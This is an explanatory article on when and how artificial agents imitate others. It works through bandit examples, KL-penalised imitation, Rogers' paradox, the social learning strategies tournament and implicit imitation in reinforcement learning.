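# When and whom artificial agents should imitate, and how imitation is weighed against their own goals

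## What does it mean for an agent to imitate, and how can that conflict with its own goal?

An artificial agent is a program that senses its situation and acts on it, such as a game player, a robot controller or an assistant that runs on a language model. It can learn what works by trying things and remembering the results (individual learning). If other agents act in the same surroundings, it can also learn from their behaviour or the results of that behaviour (social learning). The most familiar form of social learning is imitation, in which the learner reproduces what another agent does.

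Watching others can help an agent learn faster and with fewer mistakes. Bolotta and Dumas (2022), in *Social Neuro AI*, note that animals that learn this way avoid losing energy and being exposed to predators; red squirrels, for instance, open hickory nuts more easily after watching an experienced squirrel than by trial and error. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, point out that language-model agents can likewise already download skills that other agents use. But the agent being watched may be mistaken, or may be pursuing something of no use to the learner, and copying it then makes the learner less successful at its own goal.

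### A learner and two machines

Most research on the subject takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that keeps a state, which is its summary of the situation, and acts in a repeating loop. Its policy picks an action based on the state, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its state. The reward is a number that scores an action in a given state. A policy, written π, may be probabilistic, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

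The smallest problem of this kind is the bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. It has a single state, and each action ("arm") gives a random payout whose average the learner does not know. Suppose there are two machines. Machine A pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, an average of 0. Machine B pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, an average of 1. The learner keeps a value estimate for each machine, Q(A) and Q(B), which in the simplest case is the average of what that machine has paid it. With many states, the estimate must also account for future payouts. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011) defines Q as the value of taking an action in a state and then continuing to act in a given way.

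If the first pull of A happens to return +1 and the first pull of B returns −1, a learner that always picks the option with the higher estimate will pull A forever, because an average that began with +1 can never fall to −1. The remedy is exploration, which means taking actions that look worse in order to learn about them. A common method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, contrast this random exploration with directed exploration, which favours the options whose value the learner is least sure of. Both lose reward when the current favourite really is the best, a loss that copying could avoid.

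Now a second player plays the same machines and pulls A nine times in ten. This player is the demonstrator, meaning any agent whose behaviour the learner observes, whether or not it intends to teach. A learner that copies those proportions will average 0.1 points a pull, while one that has discovered B and always pulls it will average 1. The demonstrator may have had bad luck with B early on, or it may be scored differently, so that A is the better machine for it. The learner cannot tell which from the pulls alone.

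The same conflict arises in larger problems. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated foragers that search a grid for rewards alongside an expert. They note that when a forager blends the expert's behaviour into its own choices, following the expert can conflict with using what it has learned for itself.

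### Copying actions, copying results, copying winners

*Social learning in humans and other animals* separates imitation from emulation. An emulator adopts only the demonstrator's goal and works out its own actions, typically by trial and error, whereas an imitator also copies the sequence of actions. The difference matters when the observer's body is unlike the demonstrator's. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give the example of a robot with a low speed limit, which cannot mimic the movements of a fast one. It might still emulate the fast robot, for example by carrying the same box to the same shelf.

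Engineers face the same choice when they decide what counts as a good copy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) observe in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that some tasks require the expert's exact path, while others require only a similar result, which the learner can reach by a different route. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains the learner on it. Burnwal and colleagues warn that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. With the two machines, for example, pulling A nine times in ten is equally consistent with a player who has been unlucky and a player whom A pays better.

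In payoff-guided copying, the learner copies an agent because that agent's observed reward was high. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes models in which players compare their neighbours' rewards and adopt the more highly rewarded strategy, while reinforcement learners score their actions by their own results.

Different fields use these terms differently. Evolutionary game theorists call this comparison of payoffs "imitation learning", but in robotics that phrase means training on an expert's demonstrations, usually without a reward. Morishita and Suzuki, who review work on the human brain, use "emulation" for learning from other people's rewards, which is closer to payoff-guided copying than to pursuing someone else's goal.

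None of these kinds of copying necessarily serves the learner's own goal. A learner who imitates the player at machine A also takes on the losses from playing that machine. One who emulates the player may work hard for a result that is worthless to them, and payoff-guided copying helps only if what rewards the demonstrator would also reward the learner.

### What the learner can see

Which of these a learner can do depends on what it observes, and often it sees only actions. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI tutors, each with its own student, that can see one another's actions but not one another's rewards. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020), human participants watched another player choose between two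 symbols, with a question mark shown in place of the outcome. A learner in this position can copy the demonstrator, but has to judge it by something other than its success.

In other settings, agents can also see each other's rewards. In one experiment by Jha and colleagues, ten language-model agents play a bandit with 25 arms, and each may look up the last arm a peer pulled and the reward it gave. This is more informative than seeing the action alone, but a single reward is weak evidence. If the learner sees one pull of A, the worse machine, and one of B, there is a one-in-four chance that A gives +1 and B gives −1, which makes A look better.

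A learner may also see the states a demonstrator passes through without seeing the actions that led to them. Burnwal and colleagues note that when a person guides a robot's arm through a task, the angles of the joints and the forces in them can be hard or impossible to record together. Price and Boutilier built a learner for the case where only the states are visible. It uses a mentor's moves from state to state to improve its estimates of its own states and actions. It need not share the mentor's goals, and it can decide whether reproducing the mentor's actions is worthwhile.

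Finally, software agents can sometimes read each other's internals. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), many networks train side by side and copy the weights of those that perform well, where weights are the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Jha and colleagues let agents copy a peer's skill file, which contains written instructions that an agent reads when solving a task. This kind of copying transfers far more than one action. A copied network includes responses to situations in which the learner never saw the demonstrator act, and the learner can revise the text of a copied skill file.

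### When, whom and how much

Bolotta and Dumas argue that indiscriminate copying is rarely beneficial, so animals need to be selective. An artificial learner must decide when to copy and when to try things for itself. Rules for this, such as "copy when uncertain", are known as social learning strategies. The learner must also decide whom to copy, perhaps the majority or the agent that earns the most reward. When copying others conflicts with getting more reward, the weight given to imitation relative to reward must also be set.

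The answers depend on why the agent imitates. Its designers may have built imitation into its objective. In behaviour cloning, imitation is the whole objective. Burnwal and colleagues describe it as supervised learning on the expert's recorded states and actions, without the environment's reward. The agent has no other goal for imitation to conflict with. Conflict arises when designers combine reward and imitation in one objective.

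Payoff-guided copying needs no resemblance term, because the agent copies a demonstrator it can see succeeding. Learned copying needs neither that term nor a rule about successful peers, because the agent follows others after finding that this earns it reward. The setup in Jha and colleagues allows for learned copying. Each agent has its own tasks and its own reward, nobody instructs it to share or collaborate, and looking at a peer uses part of the computing budget it also needs for acting.

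These reasons lead to different behavior when the demonstrator stops being useful. Suppose the learner has established that B is better, but the demonstrator keeps pulling A. An agent with built-in imitation still has a reason to pull A, and will have it until a designer changes the objective. A payoff-guided copier will stop copying A once it sees A's poor returns. Learned copying should fade too, but only as fast as the agent learns that following the demonstrator no longer brings reward.

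### A price on departing from the demonstrator

Weighing resemblance against reward takes a number for each. Reward already is one. For resemblance, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which scores how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For a learner's policy π and a demonstrator's policy τ it is

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. In words: for each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between the learner's probability and the demonstrator's, then average these logarithms, counting each action as often as the learner takes it. The result is zero when the policies match and positive otherwise.

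The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. The player at the machines chooses A nine times in ten, so τ = (0.9, 0.1). For a learner with π = (0.5, 0.5), KL(π‖τ) is 0.51 in natural logarithms and KL(τ‖π) is 0.37. If the learner takes an action that the demonstrator never takes, KL(π‖τ) becomes infinite. Behaviour cloning, in the form Burnwal and colleagues give, uses KL(τ‖π), so it penalises the learner most for leaving out something the expert does.

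Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted programs that play well and still play like people, in the board game Diplomacy among others. They subtract a penalty from the reward. In the bandit, the learner chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ).

Here τ is the anchor policy, which the agent is penalized for departing from, and λ is the imitation weight, which sets how strong the penalty is. Jacob and colleagues chose this order of the arguments in the KL divergence because it made the theory and the programming easier, and they did not find the exact form critical in practice.

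The problem has an exact solution:

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Call the policy in the formula π\*. Some algebra turns the objective into λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the learner's choice. The second can never rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy and the only best one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) arrives at the same formula by calculus and describes it as the base policy with an exponential tilt towards reward.

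Once the learner's estimates for the two machines are accurate, Q = (0, 1). At λ = 1, machine A gets a weight of 0.9 · exp(0) = 0.9 and machine B gets 0.1 · exp(1) = 0.272. Dividing each weight by their sum gives B a probability of 0.23. This is also the learner's expected reward per pull, because A is worth 0 and B is worth 1.

| Imitation weight λ | Probability of B | KL divergence from the anchor |
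|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | under 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 2.30 |

At λ = 1, the learner knows that B is better by one point but still pulls A about three times in four. This preference for A weakens quickly as λ falls. The two actions are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.46, and the demonstrator has almost no influence at λ = 0.1. These values depend on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio Q/λ enters the formula. If every reward is multiplied by ten, λ must also be multiplied by ten to leave the policy unchanged. An action to which the anchor gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward.

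Mirzaei and colleagues use the same trade-off, with 1/α in place of λ, and interpret the penalty as the effort an agent with limited resources needs to move away from its prior policy. Under either interpretation, λ reflects how much the agent values resembling the demonstrator, not whether the demonstrator deserves trust. If the player at the machines were replaced by a device that randomly picks A nine times in ten, the formula would return the same policy.

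When the learner's estimates are accurate, any positive λ in this example reduces its reward, by 0.77 points per pull at λ = 1. One reason to use a positive λ anyway is that resembling the demonstrator is valuable in itself, as it may be for a program that must cooperate with people. The other is that the learner's estimates are poor and the demonstrator's choices provide information it lacks. In that case, the right weight depends on how much the learner has already found out and how good the demonstrator is, but a fixed λ doesn't adjust to either. Even a competent demonstrator can mislead the learner if it acts on information the learner cannot see.

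## When does copying pay, for the agent and for the group?

A learner that watches the player at machine A does not change what that player knows. But when any agent may copy, each one that stops experimenting leaves the others with less new information to copy. Copying can then be better for each agent without making the group better off.

### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, modeled when copying is beneficial, using an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", that lives in a changing world. Some snerdwumps are individual learners, who investigate the current state of the world, which takes effort, and then always act correctly. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which requires no effort, but the behavior they copy may be out of date.

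Let correct behaviour be worth 1 and incorrect behaviour 0, and let individual learning cost c. An individual learner earns 1 − c, whatever the others do. Between one generation and the next the world changes with probability u, and a change makes all earlier behaviour wrong for good. A copier therefore acts correctly only if the world has stayed the same and the agent it copied was correct. If a share p of the population copies, that agent was an individual learner with probability 1 − p, and so correct. With probability p it was another copier, which was correct with probability q. Once q has settled down,

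q = (1 − u) · [(1 − p) + p · q],

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p).

Since copying is free, q is also a copier's average payoff. (Rogers' own version has only two states of the world, so outdated behaviour is sometimes right by luck. There the formula gives the expected benefit of copying, not the chance of being right.)

With c = 0.2 and u = 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Share of copiers | Copier earns | Individual learner earns | Population average |
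|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 5/9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4/5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| everyone | 0 | – | 0 |

In Rogers' model, the first copier does better than everyone around it, so copying spreads. It spreads by natural selection, because an agent's payoff determines how many offspring it leaves. Agents that switched to whichever method had the higher payoff would reach the same mix of copiers and non-copiers. Copying stops spreading when five ninths of the population copy. Everyone then has a payoff of 0.8, the same as if nobody copied.

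Biologists call this Rogers' paradox. Some copying does help the group, whose average payoff peaks at about 0.82 when roughly a third of the agents copy. But a copier at that point still earns more than an individual learner, so more agents switch to copying until the group's gain disappears. A designer who controls all the agents could hold the share of copiers at a third, but it will not stay there if each agent pursues its own payoff.

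Better copying does not raise the population's average payoff. If copying improves, more agents copy until the advantage disappears. At the final mix, copiers earn the same as individual learners, 1 − c, which does not depend on how good copying is. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (2022) adds age groups to Rogers' model and finds that the paradox still holds. It concludes that culture raises a population's average payoff only by making individual learning more accurate or by lowering c.

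*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates a population of 1,000 people who could learn individually, copy a random person, or copy an AI system that was easy to copy and knew as much as the average person had known one step earlier. Individual learning succeeded about 63% of the time. The share of people with the right behaviour settled at about 58%, the same as without any copying, and stayed there when the AI system became even easier to copy or more reliable relative to other people. The simulated AI system only averages what people already know, so the result does not apply to one that makes its own discoveries.

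Copying can even leave a population worse off than it would be without copying. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) simulated 6,400 agents on a grid, where copiers learned from their neighbours and offspring settled next to their parents. When individual learning greatly reduced an agent's payoff, copiers took over almost the whole grid, and average payoff fell below that of a population of individual learners. Copiers beside an individual learner had the highest payoffs, so copiers kept spreading outward, leaving behind an interior where they could only copy one another. An individual learner that appeared in the interior could not spread, because its neighbours got its information without the loss of payoff from learning it themselves. The population sometimes died out in a variant where low payoffs made it shrink. These effects required both copying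 from neighbours and offspring settling near their parents.

### Copying selectively

Rogers was clear that the snerdwumps copy blindly. They do not favour successful agents or useful behaviours, improve on what they have copied, or choose between copying and investigating according to how good the available information is. The last of these limits matters a good deal, since *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (2017) reproduces the paradox in a bandit with changing payoffs when each agent either always copies or never does.

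*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) models critical social learners, which copy first and investigate for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Suppose everyone in the example above does this. Every agent ends each generation with correct behaviour, so copying works whenever the world has not changed. In the one generation in ten when it has, everyone notices and investigates, which lowers their payoff by 0.2. The average payoff is 1 − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.98, compared with 0.8 before. A pure copier in this population would average only 0.9, so blind copying cannot spread. Enquist and colleagues found the strategy stable unless copying is very unreliable, the environment changes very fast, or copying lowers an agent's payoff much more than individual learning does.

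The 0.98 figure is based on the assumption that an agent can recognise bad behaviour immediately and without any loss. An agent choosing between the two slot machines could not do this, because it would need a fair number of pulls to find out whether it had copied the right choice.

It can also pay to reverse the order, investigating first and copying only if that fails. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland found that this did better over a wide range of costs when conditions varied from place to place, because agents that copied first often picked up something unsuitable and then had to pay for individual learning as well. Their model gives a simple threshold for a lone copier among individual learners. If the demonstrator faces the same conditions as the copier with probability n, copying is free and wrong behaviour earns nothing, copying pays when

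c > 1 − n(1 − u).

With u = 0.1, copying is better than individual learning only if individual learning costs more than 0.1, assuming everyone faces the same conditions. If only half the demonstrators share the copier's conditions, that threshold rises to 0.55.

Choosing whom to learn from can also resolve the paradox. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) simulated a population that could learn from several AI systems. The population settled at 0.578, almost the same level as individual learners, but rose well above that with a procedure for choosing which agent to learn from.

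### Free riding on exploration

Even in a world that never changes, a copier depends on someone else's experiments. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) measures the benefit to the copier in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. An agent that learns alone can never stop exploring, so its total regret grows without limit, at best in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. An agent that watches a competent explorer can keep its total regret below a fixed bound.

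In one version of the result, the free rider does not need to see rewards. If the explorer's average loss per round shrinks towards zero, it must be pulling the best arm nearly all the time, so the free rider can identify that arm by counting the explorer's pulls. The player who pulls A nine times in ten fails this condition because their average loss stays at 0.9 points a pull, and a free rider who counted their pulls would pick the worse arm. The result also assumes that all agents get the same rewards from the same arms. Jung and colleagues show that when agents value arms differently, a free rider needs to know both what rewards the others received and how their preferences differ from its own.

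Every agent would like to free ride on what others learn. Jung and colleagues describe an economic model by Bolton and Harris in which agents divide their time between a safe action and a risky one whose value is unknown. The prospect of learning from others' risks draws all of them towards the safe action, although an agent that took the risk could help everyone learn sooner. However, Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, found that seeing more of one another's choices tended to help language-model agents in a game of discovery, but hurt them in a public-goods game that rewarded free riding.

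### The social learning strategies tournament

Researchers can analyse only a few simple rules by hand. For *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell, Boyd and colleagues instead offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy anyone could program, and received 104 entries.

The strategies controlled agents in a bandit with 100 arms. Most arms paid little and a few paid a lot (the payoffs came from an exponential distribution), and in each round every arm had some chance of switching to a new payoff. An agent had three possible moves:

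- Innovate revealed the exact payoff of a random arm that was new to the agent.
- Observe revealed, with some error, which arm another agent was using and what it paid.
- Exploit used an arm the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Each move took one round, so an agent earned nothing in a round it spent learning by either method. Agents died with probability 1/50 per round and were replaced by the offspring of others. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation. All entries first played one another in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under a range of conditions.

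To the organisers' surprise, strategies tended to do better the more they relied on Observe for their learning, even though Innovate took no more time and introduced no errors. Good strategies also spent little time learning, and learned mostly when payoffs had just dropped, a sign that the environment had changed.

The winner, *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by observing. It also gave less credence to old information. For an arm that paid w when the agent last had information about it, i rounds ago, it expected a payoff of

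w · (1 − d)^i + m · (1 − (1 − d)^i),

where d is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any one round and m is the average payoff over all arms. If an arm paid 10 five rounds ago, the average is 2 and d is 0.1, the estimate is 6.7. The runner-up used the same formula. What set the winner apart was that it also estimated the future value of learning now against that of exploiting now. When the organisers rewrote *discountmachine* to use only Innovate, it came last among the finalists. In a direct contest with the original, the rewritten version gained a foothold only when payoffs had a 50% chance of changing every round.

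Observe worked because agents that exploit use the best arm they know, so an observer sees arms that others have already selected, whereas Innovate returns a random arm. With exponential payoffs that average 1, the expected payoff is 1 for a random arm, 1.5 for the best of two, and about 2.3 for the best of five. When the organisers ran simulations in which copiers could not benefit from this selection, copying did badly. Observe succeeded even though 53% of Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the arm it saw. Strategies that relied on Observe also did well when observing did not reveal an arm's payoff.

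Several features of the set-up help copiers. Each arm has the same payoff for every agent, so a demonstrator's favourite is always relevant to the observer. Agents live for 50 rounds on average and face 100 arms, too few rounds to search thoroughly. The scoring also matters because it measures how far a strategy spreads, not how well a population using it does. Strategies that ranked high in the tournament tended to produce low average payoffs when everyone used them, and a mixed population of all the finalists had a lower average payoff than some lower-ranked strategies had on their own. The organisers described this as a parasitic effect of heavy copying, as Rogers' model would suggest.

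In the tournament, an Observe move occasionally returned a random arm by mistake, which brought new behaviour into the population without any agent using Innovate. Without these mistakes, populations in which every strategy learned only by observing could not keep their payoffs high. *Discountmachine* still won in mixed populations, where other strategies supplied the new behaviour.

### How agents learn to copy when uncertain

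People wrote the rules used in the tournament. In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) asked whether agents would find such rules through reward alone, and how long it would take. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) gives some reason to think people learn such rules this way, arguing that ordinary reward learning can explain key parts of a list of at least 26 known strategies.

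In Barfuss and colleagues' task, the world is in one of two states, A or B, and an agent earns +1 for choosing the action that matches the state and −1 for choosing the other. The agent sees only one of four signals, not the state itself. The signals amount to "probably A", "perhaps A", "perhaps B" and "probably B", and a noise level σ determines how often they mislead. An agent plays either alone or in a pair. In a pair, a coin flip decides who goes first, and the second agent sees the first one's choice as well as its own signal. Nobody tells the agents what the signals mean or that the other agent's choice is useful.

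Pairs did at least as well as lone agents at every noise level tested, and earned up to 14% more. When both states were equally likely, the gain was largest at a noise level of about 1.4. It was smaller at low noise because an agent's own signal was good enough, and at high noise because the other agent was guessing too.

When the states were equally likely, the second agent nearly always learned to "copy when uncertain". It followed its own signal unless that signal was weak and disagreed with the first agent's choice, in which case it copied the first agent. This rule works because, at σ = 1.4, the first agent's choice is right about 64% of the time, compared with 56% for a weak signal and 72% for a strong one. Following the rule makes the second agent right 68% of the time and raises its average reward from 0.28 to 0.36. The order of the agents is random, so each averages about 0.32, which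 is the 14% gain.

The agents learned other rules when one state was more common. At moderate noise, the second agent learned to override a weak signal only when that signal pointed to the rarer state. At higher noise, the first agent began to ignore its own weak signals for the rarer state. This made watching the first agent less useful, though the benefit partly recovered once the second agent changed its rule. Eventually the first agent chose the common state every time. The gain from copying then disappeared, because the first agent's choice no longer depended on anything it had seen.

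With only two agents, the first one can never copy, but in larger groups an agent may be watching someone who was also copying. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (2024) compares the result to a stampede started by one jumpy wildebeest, because imitation amplifies one individual's error until it outweighs what the others know.

Learning was very slow near the noise levels where one rule replaced another. The agents update by multiplying the probability of each action by exp(α · F), where F is the action's average reward and α, the learning rate, is 0.25. If one action is better by 0.1, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 40 steps. If it is better by only 0.001, this takes 4,000 steps. At the boundary between two rules, copying and not copying earn almost the same reward, so the agents take a long time to settle. They lose little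 reward from the delay, since both pairs and lone agents reached 98% of their final reward in about a tenth of the time their behaviour took to settle.

Whether agents learned faster in pairs than alone depended on how they learned. Some updated as if they had an internal model of the environment, which let them work out an action's expected reward even in situations they seldom met. Pairs of these agents settled on a rule about twice as fast as a lone agent, except near the boundaries. Agents without a model learned only in proportion to what they experienced. For them, a lone agent was about twice as fast as a pair, because each agent in a pair was idle for about half the steps and so met every situation less often.

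The speed-up for agents with a model depends on how time is counted. Barfuss and colleagues doubled the rewards in the paired task to make up for the turns each agent spends waiting, which in effect assumes that watching takes no time. If agents had to give up a turn to watch, as in the tournament, much of the speed-up would disappear, and so could the 14% gain. The internal model was also perfect from the start, whereas a real agent would have to learn it. The penalty for agents without a model is mild in practice, because a pair of them took about as long as a lone agent to reach most of what the lone agent ended up earning. Related evidence comes from deep reinforcement learning, where agents trained only on reward have needed an added model-learning component before they would learn from experts.

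### Conditions that favour copying

Rogers' formula shows how the cost of exploration and the speed of change combine. Blind copying gets a foothold only if c is greater than u, and it then spreads to a share of

p = 1 − u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)).

| Cost of individual learning | World changes 2% of the time | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% copy | none | none |
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% | none |
| 0.5 | 98% | 89% | 75% |

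Copying is attractive when exploration takes a lot of time or other resources and the world changes slowly. It is also more attractive when an agent's own evidence is ambiguous, provided the demonstrator has evidence of its own. In simulations for *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026), evolution favoured copying most strongly among agents of intermediate capacity, and more in complex environments than in simple ones.

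Copying helps the group only while enough agents are still searching, though a few may be enough. *Who, When, How (Not) to Imitate?* (Choi, 2024) found in multi-agent simulations that a group could, in some cases, learn efficiently with agents imitating as much as 98% of the time. Random imitation worked well in groups of similar agents as long as nobody copied an agent below a minimum age.

Payoffs depend heavily on when agents learn individually. In the table's bottom left corner, individual learning lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5, the world changes 2% of the time, and 98% of a population made up of blind copiers and individual learners are copiers. Everyone's payoff is 0.5. If the same agents all copied first and learned individually only when copying failed, they would still learn individually 2% of the time on average, but they would all do it just after the world had changed, and their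 payoff would be 0.99.

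## How does observed behaviour enter an agent's own decisions?

Watching another agent act might change a learner's estimate of how the world works, the value it places on an action, or just its next choice. These effects differ in how long they last and in how easily the learner's own rewards can correct them.

### Learning from where the demonstrator goes

*Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Price and Boutilier, 1999) introduced a method for a learner that sees a demonstrator's states but not its actions. The learner knows how rewarding each state would be for itself, but not yet where its own actions lead. The method changes the learner's estimate of the world.

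A learner that did know would value each state s by the Bellman equation, a standard formula in reinforcement learning:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max_a Σ P(t | s, a) · V(t).

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, P(t | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to t, and the sum runs over all next states t. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the best action.

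Implicit imitation adds one more option to the maximum:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max{ max_a Σ P(t | s, a) · V(t), Σ P_D(t | s) · V(t) }.

P_D(t | s) is the share of the demonstrator's moves out of s that ended in t. If the learner has the same abilities as the demonstrator, it can also take the demonstrator's unseen action, so the extra term becomes redundant once the learner's estimates are accurate. The term helps a great deal early on, because a beginner spreads its experience over many states and actions, while a competent demonstrator keeps repeating the same good moves.

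Suppose a learner on a grid is next to a cell worth 1, every other nearby cell is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The learner has never acted here, so it assumes that any action is equally likely to lead to each of nine cells, its own and the eight around it. Its own estimate of the state's value is therefore 0.9 · 1/9 = 0.1. But it has seen the demonstrator pass through ten times and move to the valuable cell nine times, which gives a second estimate of 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. The learner adopts the higher estimate, and later updates carry that value back to earlier cells on the demonstrator's path.

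The learner still has to find out which action produces the move. It picks the action whose results it currently estimates to be most like the demonstrator's, and relies on random exploration to correct a wrong guess.

All the values come from the learner's own rewards, so a path that doesn't lead anywhere useful to the learner gains no value because the demonstrator took it. In one experiment in Price and Boutilier's longer paper, the demonstrator travelled between two places that were neither the learner's start nor its goal. Its route ran through a shortcut lined with cells that sent any agent touching them back to the start. At first, learners found a long, safe way round whether or not they could watch the demonstrator. The one that could watch later found the shortcut and reached its goal almost twice as often as the one that could not.

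The largest gain came in a maze of 25 by 25 cells with 286 obstacles, where the best route took 133 steps and had dead ends branching off it. About one move in ten went astray. The imitating learner had reliable values after about 20,000 steps and soon reached the goal six times per 1,000 steps, the best possible rate. An otherwise similar learner without a demonstrator did not reach the goal in its first 20,000 steps. It needed about 200,000 steps to learn a dependable route, and then reached the goal only four times per 1,000 steps because it was still exploring heavily. Reducing its exploration sooner would have slowed its learning further.

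These results depend on strong assumptions. The learner could always observe the demonstrator's state, was given its own reward for every state in advance, and acted in an environment small enough to store as a table.

### When the demonstrator's record is thin

The maximum in the augmented equation makes the learner vulnerable to overestimates. If the demonstrator rarely visits a state, P_D is little more than a guess there, and if that guess makes the value too high, the maximum will select the overestimate. The learner cannot correct this by acting, because its own experience does not change its estimate of what the demonstrator would do.

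Price and Boutilier therefore compare cautious versions of the two estimates. For each, the learner subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the estimate is:

V⁻ = V − c · σ.

The learner then uses whichever estimate has the higher V⁻. Suppose a state's estimated value is 0.5 with a σ of 0.45 when based on a guess about the demonstrator's action, and 0.09 with a σ of 0.09 when based on the learner's own well-tested experience. With c = 5, the cautious values are 0.5 − 5 × 0.45 = −1.75 and 0.09 − 5 × 0.09 = −0.36, so the learner uses the estimate from its own experience.

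The experiment used a grid with a goal worth 1 and four "islands" worth 5 that no agent could enter. The learner initially thought diagonal moves might be possible, which would have let it reach the islands. The demonstrator walked round the outside, so the learner never saw evidence that such moves were impossible. With c = 0, which switches the test off, the learner consistently got stuck near the islands. With c = 5, it consistently escaped and did only slightly worse than a learner with no demonstrator.

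Even with this test, the learner may settle for the demonstrator's route when a better one exists. In theory, it will find its own best policy if it explores for long enough, but in practice designers reduce exploration early to benefit from the demonstration. Price and Boutilier suggest that the real decision is how much to explore beyond what is needed to reconstruct the demonstrator's policy. In their simulations, learners needed to explore more when the states where their best action differed from the demonstrator's formed long unbroken stretches, far from any state where the two agreed.

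### When the demonstrator can do things the learner cannot

A different problem arises if the learner has watched the demonstrator many times and is rightly confident about where the demonstrator goes, but has no action that leads there. The confidence test doesn't detect this problem, because the estimate is accurate for the demonstrator even though the learner can't make the same move.

The longer paper adds a feasibility test for this case. For each of its own actions and each possible next state, the learner computes

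| P(t | s, a) − P_D(t | s) | / σ,

where σ now reflects the uncertainty in both estimates. If this ratio is above a threshold for any next state, the learner concludes that a is not the demonstrator's action. If it rules out every action in this way, it stops using the demonstrator's moves in that state. Until it has enough data, it assumes that it can match the demonstrator. That assumption tends to correct itself, because an inflated value draws the learner to the state, where it collects the data it needs.

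Price and Boutilier tried a feasibility test with a demonstrator that moved north, south, east and west, and a learner that could move north, south, north-east and south-west. Without the test, the learner often got stuck trying to move east, and in the long run it did worse than a learner with no demonstrator. With the test, it found the best route faster than both of those learners.

Giving up on a move can also be a mistake, because the learner may lose its only evidence that something valuable lies beyond it. A learner that cannot go east can still reach the same place by going north-east and then south. In *k-step repair*, the learner first checks whether it already knows a route of at most k steps that rejoins the demonstrator's path. If not, it temporarily keeps the high value and searches nearby at random. After a fixed number of failed searches, it gives up on the demonstrator's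 move.

One experiment shows why repair matters. A river three steps wide lay between the learner and the goal, and each step in the water carried a penalty of 0.2. A learner with only the feasibility test tried to cross, found that it could not copy a crucial move, and avoided the river from then on. A learner that also had repair (k = 3) kept incurring the penalty while it searched, then found a way across and quickly settled on the best route. A learner without a demonstrator reached the goal in only one of ten runs.

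### Changing a choice or changing a value

Implicit imitation cannot help the learner choose between the two slot machines. There is only one state, so the demonstrator's moves give no information about where actions lead. The learner sees only which machine the demonstrator chose.

Najar and colleagues compared three ways a learner could use such a choice. Each starts from a learner that updates its values from its own rewards. After choosing option c and receiving reward r, it sets

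Q(c) ← Q(c) + α_p · [r − Q(c)],

where α_p, the private learning rate, is the fraction of the gap between expectation and reward that it closes each time.

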